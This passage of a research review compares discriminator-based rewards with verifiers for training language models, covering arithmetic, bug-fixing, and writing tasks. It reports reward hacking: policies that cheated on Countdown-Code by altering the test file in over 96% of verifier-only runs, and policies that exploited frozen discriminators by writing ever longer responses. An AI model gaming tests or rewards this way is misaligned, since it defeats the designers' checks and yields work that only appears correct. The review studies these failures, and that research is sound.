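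The relation between score and error is more direct evidence about the reward, because it bears on the ranking test. Bou and colleagues measured error in the arithmetic tasks as the distance from the target, as a fraction of the target, and in formulas as the sum of the differences in atom counts. Higher scores went with smaller errors in all three tasks, and the relation was stronger for larger discriminators on the arithmetic tasks. A correlation across many questions could partly reflect which questions are easy, whereas GRPO uses only differences between answers to the same question. A correlation calculated within each question would therefore be stronger evidence.

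On multiplication, the discriminator's accuracy at identifying sources fell to about 50%, yet its scores still tracked error. Both are possible under the formula for D*, because a discriminator can recognise wrong answers even when it can't tell whether a right answer came from the policy or the reference. Its best strategy is to label every right answer as a reference and every wrong one as the policy's. If the policy is right with probability p, this strategy has an accuracy of 1 − p/2, which is only 52.5% for a policy that is right 95% of the time.

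On Countdown-Code, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above chance. Bou and colleagues point out that these puzzles can have several solutions, so the policy may tend to produce different ones from GPT-5.5, which wrote the references.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Cai and colleagues call their method RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). Its discriminator reasons about an unlabelled pair consisting of one demonstration and one policy answer, then picks one or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the discriminator receives a reward of 1 for picking the demonstration, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. Declaring a tie therefore has a higher expected reward whenever its best guess has less than a 55% chance of being right. The policy receives 1 if the discriminator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

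This set-up simplifies the discriminator's task on questions with a single right answer. If the policy's answer is right, the two answers agree and a tie is the obvious verdict. The discriminator has to determine which answer is right only when they differ. After about 150 training steps, it chose a tie about 70% of the time.

The rewards can also favor wrong answers. A right answer that ties with the demonstration receives 0.6, while a wrong answer that beats it receives 1. Ignoring ties between different answers, a wrong answer therefore has a higher expected reward if it wins more than 60% of its comparisons. This may not have mattered much in practice, because tie rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 led to similar validation accuracies, between 40.2% and 42.0%.

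Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on two mathematical tasks that differ in how hard it is to check an answer. In their version of Countdown, the policy has to search for a way to combine four numbers to make 24, but checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems, and checking an answer often means solving the problem from scratch. The last column of the table shows the discriminator's improvement over the untrained model as a share of the verifier's improvement.

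| Task and model | Untrained | SFT | Discriminator | Verifier | Share of the verifier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 60% |

Most of these accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. The discriminator nearly matched the verifier where answers were easy to check, but achieved only a little over half of the verifier's gain where they were hard to check. That share barely changed with larger models, although the discriminator also got larger because the same model served as both the policy and the discriminator.

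On Countdown, the policy learned to search. In one example, it tried twenty expressions, noting whether each was too high or too low, until it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). This ability depends on having enough tokens to reason. With a limit of 256 tokens, the method reached 33.1%, worse than SFT. A policy trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens reached 61.3% when allowed 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7%. As in the experiments of Bou and colleagues, much of the advantage over SFT seems to come from letting the policy work out its answers.

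The discriminator's reasoning also affected accuracy. When Cai and colleagues removed it from the 1.5B model on DeepMath, the discriminator ended up declaring a tie every time, and accuracy was 35.9% instead of 41.3%. Accuracy was 36.9% when the discriminator judged each answer alone instead of in pairs, and 38.6% when it had no tie option.

They also had the trained discriminator choose among several policy answers, which is a version of the ranking test. Sixteen answers to each DeepMath problem entered a knockout tournament, and the discriminator voted four times on each pair. For the 7B model, accuracy rose from 57.8% with a single answer to 68.4% with the tournament winner. These pairs contained no demonstration, so the discriminator could not succeed by noticing agreement with a reference. Picking the most common of the sixteen answers would probably also raise accuracy without a discriminator,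 so it would be a useful baseline.

### Human-like fixes that still fail

In VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), Damani and colleagues keep the verifier and multiply its output by the discriminator's score. The verifier is meant to teach correctness, and the discriminator to teach whatever else the demonstrations have in common. To see what each part contributes, they also trained policies on the discriminator's score alone.

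For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human-written fix and a set of tests. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the discriminator was a copy of it with an added layer that outputs a score. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, but not the policy's reasoning. They measured accuracy and how many tokens each fix added or removed.

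With the discriminator alone, the policy made small edits but did not become more accurate. With the verifier alone, it became more accurate but tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in its prompt not to. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

Damani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations teach editing style more easily than correctness, because the size of an edit is visible but whether a program works is only implicit. In one of their examples, a faulty Python program sorts a list and stores the result in the same line, which stores an empty value instead of the list. The SFT model corrected a different mistake but left this one. The combined method moved the sorting to its own line, and the program worked. The two fixes look much the same, so a discriminator may have little to go on unless it knows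 what that line does.

If every human fix passes the tests, an ideal discriminator would give failing programs a score of zero. This discriminator evidently didn't come close. If the policy's early edits were larger than human ones, edit size may also have given it an easier cue.

The second test of correctness was Countdown-Code. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, first went through SFT on demonstrations written by o4-mini. These were deliberately flawed, with 10% cheating by changing the test file. The verifier was also flawed, because it ran whatever test file the policy returned.

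Policies trained on the verifier alone cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With the combined reward, cheating fell to about 1%, and the share of puzzles really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Policies trained on the discriminator alone rarely cheated, but their puzzle solving barely improved. Multiplying the two rewards was important because, when Damani and colleagues added them instead, a cheating answer could still receive the verifier's reward even if the discriminator gave it a very low score.

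The low rate of cheating is good for the designers, but an ideal discriminator wouldn't produce it. Suppose that 1% of the policy's passing answers cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. If we treat all cheating answers as one kind, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91, and an honest one 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or 0.48. It would therefore encourage cheating until cheating was about as common as in the demonstrations.

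The order of events may explain why this didn't happen. Cheating rose briefly at around step 30, and Damani and colleagues think the discriminator then learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written an answer. Half of the discriminator's negative examples were sampled at random from the whole run, so cheating answers from that period could have stayed among the negatives long after the policy stopped producing them. If so, the policy ended up cheating less than its demonstrators partly because the discriminator was still training on the policy's old answers.

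### Why the results conflict

Countdown-Code offers the most direct comparison because a discriminator alone succeeded for one group and failed for the other. The two versions differed in many ways.

| | Bou and colleagues | Damani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT |
| Discriminator | 1.7B to 32B | 3B |
| Discriminator's view of the answer | The expression, and whether the test file changed | Both complete files |
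| Demonstrations | All correct | 10% cheating |
| Maximum response length | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Policy responses during training | About 2 million by step 4,000 | About 120,000 |
| Result with the discriminator alone | 0.718 (1.7B) and 0.878 (32B) | Little improvement |

Bou and colleagues showed that discriminator size matters by varying it while holding the policy and training settings fixed. On Countdown-Code, increasing it from 1.7B to 32B raised the score by 0.16. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even their 1.7B discriminator led to a score of 0.718, well above the 0.449 for SFT. Part of that 0.718 may come from reasoning ability that Qwen3 models already have before this training.

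Training length is another plausible cause. Damani and colleagues trained for one pass through their 15,000 puzzles, or about 117 updates. That was enough to triple the policy's accuracy when the reward included a verifier, but a discriminator has to learn what to reward before the policy can learn from it. Cai and colleagues also found that their method needed more training steps than a verifier to reach similar accuracy on Countdown. But extra training doesn't always help. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with smaller discriminators stopped improving on Countdown-Code or got worse.

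Both groups pause the discriminator's training when it becomes too accurate, which might prevent it from learning to check answers. If the policy is right 20% of the time, a discriminator that recognised every wrong answer would be 90% accurate. Damani and colleagues pause training at 80%, which a discriminator might reach using surface features alone. But Bou and colleagues pause at 75% on this task and still get good results, perhaps because they limit how many updates in a row the discriminator can miss.

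The form of the answers probably also matters. An integer has almost no style, so a discriminator can separate integers from different sources only by their values. On Countdown-Code, Bou and colleagues removed most other variation by showing the discriminator only the expression and whether the test file had changed. A discriminator that sees a complete program can use many other clues, such as variable names and the size of the edit.

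Full mathematical solutions also contain such clues. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applied Ye and colleagues' method, which scores the whole response, to mathematics and found that it improved the policy less than other methods that train on the policy's own responses. The paper suggests that the discriminator could distinguish the teacher from the policy so easily that it gave nearly the same score to all the policy's responses to a given problem. Ye and colleagues begin by fine-tuning the policy on the teacher's responses while training the discriminator on the same data, and they found this stage crucial for keeping the policy and discriminator in balance.

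The results as a whole best fit the explanation that a discriminator teaches correctness when it can already check the answers. A small model can evaluate an arithmetic expression, and discriminators did well on most tasks of this kind. On general mathematics, they achieved a little over half of the verifier's gain. Judging whether a program works without running it or reasoning about it is harder still, and the discriminator did not teach correctness on that task. This explanation does not account for the failure of Damani and colleagues' discriminator on Countdown-Code, so training length and the discriminator's input remain plausible causes of that failure.

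A discriminator may also catch a smaller share of wrong answers as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. This is one reason to make the discriminator larger than the policy.

The explanations are hard to separate because a larger model starts with more knowledge and can also learn more from the demonstrations. It would help to repeat the bug-fixing experiment with a much larger discriminator, let it reason before scoring, and train for several thousand steps. If accuracy still didn't improve, the more likely cause would be the difficulty of checking programs or the stylistic clues in them.

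### Learned from the demonstrations or already known?

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the discriminator supplied useful information. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates why Qwen2.5-Math models improved on benchmarks even when their rewards were random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers. It hypothesises that such training prompts a model to retrieve answers it had memorised.

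Cai and colleagues used general Qwen2.5 models instead of the mathematical versions, but some of their gain on DeepMath could have a similar cause. When their discriminator lost its reasoning and declared every pair a tie, the policy had nothing to learn from, but the best checkpoint from that run was still 6.3 points above the untrained model, about half of the full method's gain. That checkpoint may date from before the discriminator collapsed. The policy also shares its weights with the discriminator, so practice at judging answers might have helped it solve problems. Weight sharing probably explains little of the gain, though, because separate models reached 39.4%, only 1.9 points below the full method.

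Training the same policy on random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the discriminator. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different checkpoints of a model on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the outcomes differed. Random rewards also brought little improvement when the prompts were random tokens with no hint of a task. A fair control would therefore need the same checkpoint and prompts as the main experiment. Random rewards are unlikely to explain the rise from 2.0% to 54.4% on Countdown, or why Bou and colleagues got better results from the same policy with a larger discriminator.

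If the discriminator did cause most of these gains, it could have learned what counts as correct from the demonstrations or known it already. The prompts suggest that it already knew. In the multiplication task, the discriminator's prompt describes option A as an "exact-product reference". The Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid solution. Cai and colleagues' prompt asks which of two answers is correct, and in their examples the discriminator recalculates an expression or solves an integral to decide. In these tasks, the designers stated much of the intended objective in the prompt. The prompt for molecular formulas asks only whether an answer is a reference or model-generated, but the question being answered makes the goal obvious.

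The effect of size may also come mainly from prior knowledge, because larger discriminators start out better at arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with a 30B language model as the verifier reached a reward of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4B one. The larger verifier worked better even though verifiers of this kind don't learn from demonstrations by competing with the policy.

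Demonstrations can still convey something that the prompts leave out. Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write research abstracts, and it learned to write biomedical ones although neither the policy's prompt nor the discriminator's prompt named the field. Both models had presumably already learned what biomedical research looks like, so the demonstrations only had to indicate which kind of abstract to write.

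If the designers want correct products and the reward favours them, it doesn't matter to them where the discriminator learned to multiply. But its reliance on prior knowledge limits what we can infer from success on arithmetic about tasks that no available model can check, because the demonstrations for those tasks would have to supply much more of the knowledge.

A first experiment could measure how well the discriminator ranks policy answers before and after training on references, using the same prompt. If its ranking doesn't improve, it has learned little about correctness from the references. Ranking is a better measure than training a policy against the frozen discriminator, because that policy might fail by exploiting the discriminator's errors.

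A second experiment could change one digit in every reference product but keep the prompt. The right answer would then never appear among the references, so an ideal discriminator would score it zero. If the policy became more accurate anyway, the discriminator must be relying on its prompt or on an ability to multiply that it already had.

The most informative test would use a rule that no model could have seen before. Researchers could invent ten ways of combining two numbers, such as multiplying them and then swapping the last two digits. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces, so they would first fine-tune the policy to use all ten rules equally often. The references would follow just one rule, and the discriminator's prompt would not mention any. If the policy settled on the references' rule and applied it to new numbers, that choice could only have come from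 the references. Repeating the test with discriminators of different sizes would show whether larger ones are better at learning an unfamiliar objective or just know more familiar ones.

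## Which surface features does a discriminator reward, and does retraining it help?

A discriminator rewards any feature that helps separate demonstrations from policy outputs, and length is the best-documented example. In two studies, retraining the discriminator stopped policies from writing ever longer responses, although most still wrote more than the demonstrators did. Retraining doesn't guarantee that the discriminator will reward what the designers wanted, because the next feature it rewards may be just as superficial.

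### Every difference adds to the score

Suppose that 90% of demonstrations are correct and 80% have headings, while only 60% of policy outputs are correct and 20% have headings. If the two features are independent within each source, the ideal logit is the sum of two log ratios, one for correctness and one for headings:

| | Headings | No headings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.79 | −0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.00 | −2.77 |

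Adding headings raises the logit by 2.77, while being correct raises it by only 1.79, because the policy differs from the demonstrators more in its use of headings than in its accuracy. The calculation does not distinguish incidental features, such as headings, from accuracy.

Suppose the policy then learns to use headings 80% of the time. The ratio for headings becomes 1, and its logarithm becomes 0. A retrained discriminator therefore gives every correct response 0.41 and every wrong one −1.39. A frozen discriminator would keep adding 2.77 for headings, and the policy would learn to use them in every response.

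Length is a bigger problem because a policy can always write more. Suppose demonstrations average 500 tokens and policy outputs 400, and both lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150. If the two sources differ only in length, an ideal discriminator's logit rises by 0.0044 for every extra token, without limit. It gives a 500-token response a score of 0.56 and a 1,500-token response a score of 0.99. A 1,500-token response is very unlikely under either distribution, but it is less unlikely under the demonstration distribution. So a frozen discriminator can reward a policy for writing longer responses than the demonstrations, even if its scores are accurate on its training data.

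### Irrelevant details in robot imitation

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier case of this problem in robotics. The researchers trained simulated robot arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. A GAIL discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations. It scored new human demonstrations below 0.5, as if the robot had produced them. When the researchers started the robot's training episodes from the memorised positions, which made that cue useless, the robot did much better.

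Their remedy, TRAIL, needs two extra sets of images, one from the demonstrations and one from the robot, that differ only in irrelevant ways. They used the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. The discriminator trains as usual on the full data, but whenever it can tell the two extra sets apart, an additional term trains it not to. TRAIL also ends an episode early once the robot seems to be succeeding.

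Without the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 155 out of 200, and GAIL with the same early stopping scored about 165. With them, TRAIL scored about 180 and GAIL about 30. TRAIL still needed random distortions of the images. Without these distortions, it scored about 10 on the harder version. Żołna and colleagues argue that general-purpose regularisation can't replace the early frames, because the irrelevant cue is often easier to learn than the relevant one, and a simpler discriminator may rely on it even more.

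Applying TRAIL to text would require pairs of texts that differ in source but not in quality. These are hard to find because even the opening words of a response can reveal a good plan as well as a verbal habit. Sun and van der Schaar tried a different precaution in earlier work, using the fine-tuned policy's outputs instead of the original demonstrations as the discriminator's positive examples, so that both classes came from closely related models.

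*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) proposes a penalty that doesn't require collecting irrelevant examples. It assumes that the data come from several settings, such as different demonstrators, and that a relevant feature predicts the source equally well in all of them. If multiplying the discriminator's output by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce its classification loss in one setting, the discriminator is underconfident or overconfident there, which suggests that it relies on a cue whose strength varies between settings. The penalty for each setting is the squared slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier, measured at 1.

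The evidence for this penalty is mixed. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested four penalty strengths with two algorithms and four training schedules in a simple navigation task. The penalised version beat the unpenalised one in only 16 of the 32 comparisons, although they describe the benefit as consistent. On simulated walking and running, it did better in all 16 comparisons, though results varied widely between runs. These locomotion tasks had no deliberately added irrelevant cue, so the gains might come from general stabilisation.

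For language models, demonstrations from several authors could supply the settings. The penalty should then discourage cues peculiar to one author, but not habits that all the authors share.

### A reward with eight named features

It is hard to know which features a discriminator rewards when it reads raw text. Wiliński and colleagues made those features visible with PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), which reduces every response to eight numbers. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five describe the mix of topics, based on which words tend to occur together. The last is the length in tokens divided by 2,048.

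The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so the weight of each term is easy to read. The reward is log D. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and the policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each audience had its own discriminator, which Wiliński and colleagues either froze after an initial fit or refitted with every new batch of policy responses. When refitting, they gave half the weight to the initial data and half to responses from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations.

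Retraining the discriminator made a large difference when the policy had already gone through SFT. With frozen discriminators, average output length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. With retraining, it rose from 553 to 648.

The AUC is the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random policy response. On held-out prompts, it fell to 0.076 under the frozen discriminators, which means they scored the policy response above the expert demonstration in about 92% of comparisons. With refitting, the AUC stayed near 0.54, close to chance.

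The weights show how length could have this effect. The adult discriminator had coefficients of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square, a negative interaction between length and helpfulness, and a positive one between length and harmlessness. Leaving out the topic terms, lengthening a response rated 9 out of 10 on both qualities from 574 to 1,480 tokens would add about 2.7 to the logit, multiplying the estimated odds that it is a demonstration by about 15.

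To measure quality, Wiliński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each trained policy with the original Instruct model, and excluded ties. After SFT alone, the policy won 79.0% of comparisons. Further training gave these results:

| Starting point and features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Instruct, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| SFT, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
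| Instruct, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

When the features included length, training against the frozen reward undid most of SFT's gains. Without length, the frozen and refitted rewards performed about equally well. Refitting therefore helped mainly by controlling length, and deleting length from the features worked nearly as well or better. The results with and without length come from separate rounds of judging, so small differences between them mean little. Deleting a feature also requires knowing which one to delete, and a discriminator given the full text could still infer its length.

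Oddly, length moved far from the demonstrations' length only in runs that started from the SFT model. In runs from the Instruct model, it stayed close under either schedule. This is probably because SFT had already removed most of the real differences between the policy's outputs and the demonstrations. At the start of the refitted run from SFT, the discriminators' AUC was only 0.52, compared with 0.83 from Instruct. The frozen discriminators were initially fitted the same way, so they presumably had just as little to learn from. Their weights on length may have reflected small or accidental differences in the sample, which GRPO then enlarged.

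Starting from SFT, the refitted policy became less like the demonstrations on the eight features, even as the judge's ratings improved. A measure of distance between the two sets of features roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. This can happen because the logistic regression can't tell the two apart once the averages of its terms match, even if other differences remain. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement in ratings may also reflect the judge's preferences in style or length.

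PARED's features include two direct measures of what the designers wanted, helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, so its success doesn't show that demonstrations alone revealed the objective. Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies on the plain average of these ratings, without a discriminator. After SFT, Qwen's win rate was 73.8% with the plain average and 85.8% with PARED, while Gemma 3 4B's was 75.9% with the plain average and 61.8% with PARED. Learning the feature weights from demonstrations therefore helped Qwen but hurt Gemma.

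### Longer answers under co-training

In PARED, refitting only changes the weights on a fixed list of features. A discriminator that reads the whole response can also change which features it uses. Ye and colleagues used this kind in generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Their discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with an added layer that outputs a score, and it trains on pairs of teacher and policy responses. The two models first train jointly for one epoch on about 200,000 GPT-5-Chat responses, then train against each other for two more.

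For comparison, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a policy, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two epochs, and then froze the discriminator. Responses in this run reached 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. The researchers report that the co-trained version stayed stable for thousands of steps with no sign of exploiting the reward.

Their own length measurements make that conclusion less certain. On test prompts from the same source as the training data, the teacher averaged 329 tokens:

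| Policy | Before training | After SFT | After GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

Every policy trained with GAD wrote 13% to 33% more than the teacher. Ye and colleagues suggest that GAD preserves the original length of a policy's responses. That roughly fits the other three sets of prompts, but on this set all five policies wrote longer responses than they had before training. The researchers chose checkpoints by GPT-4o grade from those with acceptable response lengths, so the table may understate how far length drifted during training.

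GPT-4o gave the 14B policy a score of 52.1 and its teacher 51.7, even though a perfect copy of the teacher would only have equalled it. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which could favour longer answers. Human raters also preferred GAD to both the original models and SFT in nearly all comparisons, so the improvement doesn't only reflect GPT-4o's preferences, though people may like longer answers too.

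Co-training therefore seems to limit the growth in length without eliminating it. Refitted PARED shows the same pattern, with responses that ended up 22% longer than the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues also had trouble with length when their discriminator read whole stories.

Designers can also choose a schedule between the two extremes. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a policy that writes chords and earns a task reward plus a discriminator reward of −log(1 − D). The discriminator trains only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63 for a typical piece. It therefore stays frozen until the policy's chords start to pass as real music. This should keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, but the policy can exploit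 an error in the discriminator until the average reward exceeds 1.

### Good separation, weak ranking

Retraining can stop a policy from exploiting an old cue, but the new score still has to rank the policy's responses sensibly. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by fitting PARED to responses from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and using the reward to choose the best of sixteen responses. The discriminators separated demonstrations from the model's responses with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children, but the chosen response beat a random one in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. For adults alone, the figure was 54.1%, which is consistent with no benefit.

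This gap may reflect the cues behind the high AUC as well as the limited variety among the sixteen responses. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the expert instructions and one with neutral instructions, the AUC for the two audiences combined fell from 0.875 to 0.676. Much of the original separation therefore seems to have depended on which model wrote the text, which is little help in choosing between sixteen responses from one model.

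*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more general reason for weak ranking. GAD trains its discriminator on the gap between the teacher's score and each policy response's score. If the teacher's score and the average policy score stay fixed, the loss is lowest when all the policy's responses get the same score. For example, if the teacher's response scores 2 and two policy responses both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. Changing the policy scores to 1 and −1 leaves their average at 0 but raises the loss to 0.18.

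An ideal discriminator can still give the policy's responses different scores, because the ideal score is the log density ratio. The same features appear in the teacher's responses, so scoring a teacher-like policy response higher can help the discriminator across the whole dataset. But training gives no direct benefit for ranking the policy's responses, so the discriminator learns to separate them only by features that also help it identify the teacher.

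Cui and colleagues found that in about 8.5% of groups in a 1,500-step GAD run, the standard deviation of the scores was less than 0.15 times the standard deviation across all responses. This share hardly changed during training. Small random errors can reorder scores this close together, and GRPO magnifies the resulting differences.

Their solution adds a penalty that pushes each group's sorted scores toward evenly spaced percentiles of a normal distribution. This cut the share of tightly bunched groups to under 2%, and each remaining one consisted of eight identical responses. Benchmark grades also improved. But the penalty pushes scores apart even when the responses are equally good, and scoring by a surface feature would satisfy it as well as scoring by a relevant one.

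### Methods that do without a discriminator

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a method using old policy outputs can do well, which suggests that continual retraining is not essential. They collected one response per prompt from the untrained policy, paired it with GPT-5-Chat's response, and never updated the collection. After a short round of SFT, they trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

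SODA equalled or beat GAD's published grades in 15 of 16 combinations of policy and prompt set, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7B policy took about 4 hours instead of 40. Refreshing the rejected responses lowered Qwen2.5-3B's grade from 49.2 to 48.5 when done at step 100, and to 47.8 when done at step 200. Chen and colleagues think this happened because the improved policy's responses were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. The source of the rejected responses did matter, since using another model's responses lowered the grade to 48.0.

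These results are consistent with the failures of frozen discriminators. A frozen discriminator fails when reinforcement learning finds new responses that the stale reward scores too highly. DPO trains on a fixed set of texts, so it doesn't search for such responses. SODA's advantage over GAD may also depend on the set-up. In the PARED experiments, DPO with saved policy responses reached 82.0% after SFT, slightly below refitted PARED's 85.8%.

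*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* replaces the discriminator with explicit criteria. For each problem, GPT-5.2 reads four of its own solutions and eight from the policy, and writes 4 to 12 criteria that describe what the policy's solutions lack. It then checks each solution against the criteria without seeing which model wrote it. On a 2024 mathematics competition, this method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 24.2% to 65.0%, while GAD reached only 27.5%.

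Most of that advantage comes from having a strong model assess the mathematics, since a single overall grade from GPT-5.2 led to 62.5% accuracy. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 the source of each solution, its assessments became less useful and accuracy dropped to 61.8%. This result is relevant to discriminators because their labels contain only information about the source.

A second measurement in the same paper shows that resemblance to a teacher can be a poor guide to correctness. The researchers scored solutions by how likely a teacher model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was to write them, averaged over tokens. A correct solution outscored a wrong one only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Rubric scores ranked the correct one higher 90% of the time.

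### Does co-training progress from shallow to deep features?

A hopeful view of co-training is that it forms a curriculum. The discriminator first uses obvious differences, such as headings or length, and has to learn deeper ones once the policy has matched those. This happened in the headings example, where the headings term vanished once the policy matched the demonstrators' use of headings, and correctness alone determined the score.

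Some of the evidence fits this view. After refitting, PARED stopped rewarding extra length once the policy's responses were long enough. Ye and colleagues found that their GAD policy shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher than the SFT policy did, yet received better grades, so it had learned more than the teacher's most common phrases. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, the policy's token choices became more like the teacher's early in training and then less so, while accuracy kept rising. This last pattern most resembles a curriculum, but the reward included a check of the mathematics from the start. The pattern therefore suggests that policies learn style quickly, not that a discriminator starts rewarding correctness by itself.

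The sequence can also run in reverse. If the policy in the headings example had become 90% correct before it changed its formatting, the score would have stopped depending on correctness and depended only on headings. Żołna and colleagues describe this reversal in robots. As the robot gets better at the task, its behaviour no longer distinguishes it from the human demonstrator, and the discriminator relies on details such as the colour of the gripper. They therefore cut successful episodes short, so that the robot's data contains few successes. Success then remains a sign of the demonstrator, and the discriminator keeps rewarding it.

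The discriminator therefore learns last whichever features are hardest for the policy to match, whether they are deep or superficial. Text is more favourable than robotics here because a robot can't change its gripper's colour, whereas a language model chooses every token of its response, and length and headings are easier to change than accuracy on hard problems. Some superficial traces may still be difficult to remove, such as a small model's slightly unusual choice of words. As long as these traces reliably identify the policy, training gives the discriminator little pressure to learn anything else.

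A curriculum also needs a discriminator that can learn its later stages. PARED's discriminator can detect a factual error only if the error changes one of its eight input numbers, most likely Gemma's helpfulness rating. Restricting the inputs this way protects against unwanted cues, but it also hides any part of the objective that the designers didn't think to measure. A discriminator that reads the whole output may still be unable to use what it reads, as Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment suggested.

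Making the discriminator larger does not reliably help. In GAD, doubling the discriminator from 7B to 14B lowered a 7B policy's grade slightly, from 50.8 to 50.5, and using a 7B discriminator with a 3B policy lowered that policy's grade from 48.9 to 47.8. Bou and colleagues found that larger discriminators helped on arithmetic, where the designers had removed most stylistic cues. In open conversation, a larger discriminator may just get better at recognising the policy's style.

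Finally, a co-trained discriminator can forget what it learned earlier, whereas a curriculum should build on it. Once a fault disappears from the policy's current outputs, the discriminator's new data no longer trains it to penalise that fault, which may then return. Ma and colleagues tried to solve this problem by keeping old outputs among the negatives.

### A reward that has to keep changing

Even a successful curriculum would not produce a reward that represents the designers' objective. The intended answer length stayed the same throughout the PARED experiment, but the reward for length had to change whenever the policy did. In the frozen version, the score at first ranked demonstrations barely above policy responses, but it ended up ranking responses nearly three times as long above the demonstrations. A reward that represented the intended length would have given those responses lower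 scores whenever the policy produced them.

A reward that changes with retraining isn't necessarily wrong, since any estimate may need revision as data accumulate, but it matters where the revisions lead. AIRL has a separate learned part that can settle at the demonstrator's log-probability, but GAD and PARED don't. As their policies approach the demonstrations, the ideal scores for different responses become more alike, and further revision removes information about what makes one response better than another.

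PARED slows this loss by keeping half the weight on its initial data, so its final reward still partly reflects how the demonstrations differed from an earlier policy. To keep one of these rewards, a designer would have to choose between an early version, which a policy can exploit by overshooting, and a late one, which may hardly distinguish good responses from bad.

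## In open-ended writing, does passing for the reference text mean matching its quality?

Passing for the reference text means matching its quality only if the evaluator can detect every difference that affects quality. A policy that reproduced the demonstrations exactly would be as good as they are, and any evaluator would have to guess which was which. But real evaluators miss some differences. In one experiment, people with biomedical training could not tell generated grant abstracts from real ones, even though the policy that wrote them had no research to report.

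### Three different measures

Researchers have used three kinds of measure for writing that no verifier can check. The fooling rate is how often an evaluator, shown a reference and a policy output, mistakes the reference for the generated text. A feature comparison counts how often properties such as a dark tone occur in each set of texts. The win rate is how often an evaluator prefers the policy's text to the reference. The measures give different results for a policy that writes better than the demonstrators:

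| Measure | Perfect copy of the demonstrations | Better writer than the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 50% | Below 50% if the evaluator spots the difference |
| Distance between feature distributions | 0 | Above 0 if the improvement changes those features |
| Win rate | 50% | Above 50% |

The first two measures assess resemblance to the reference text, which is also what a discriminator rewards. Only the win rate assesses quality directly, and it is no more reliable than the evaluator's taste.

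### Abstracts about oysters

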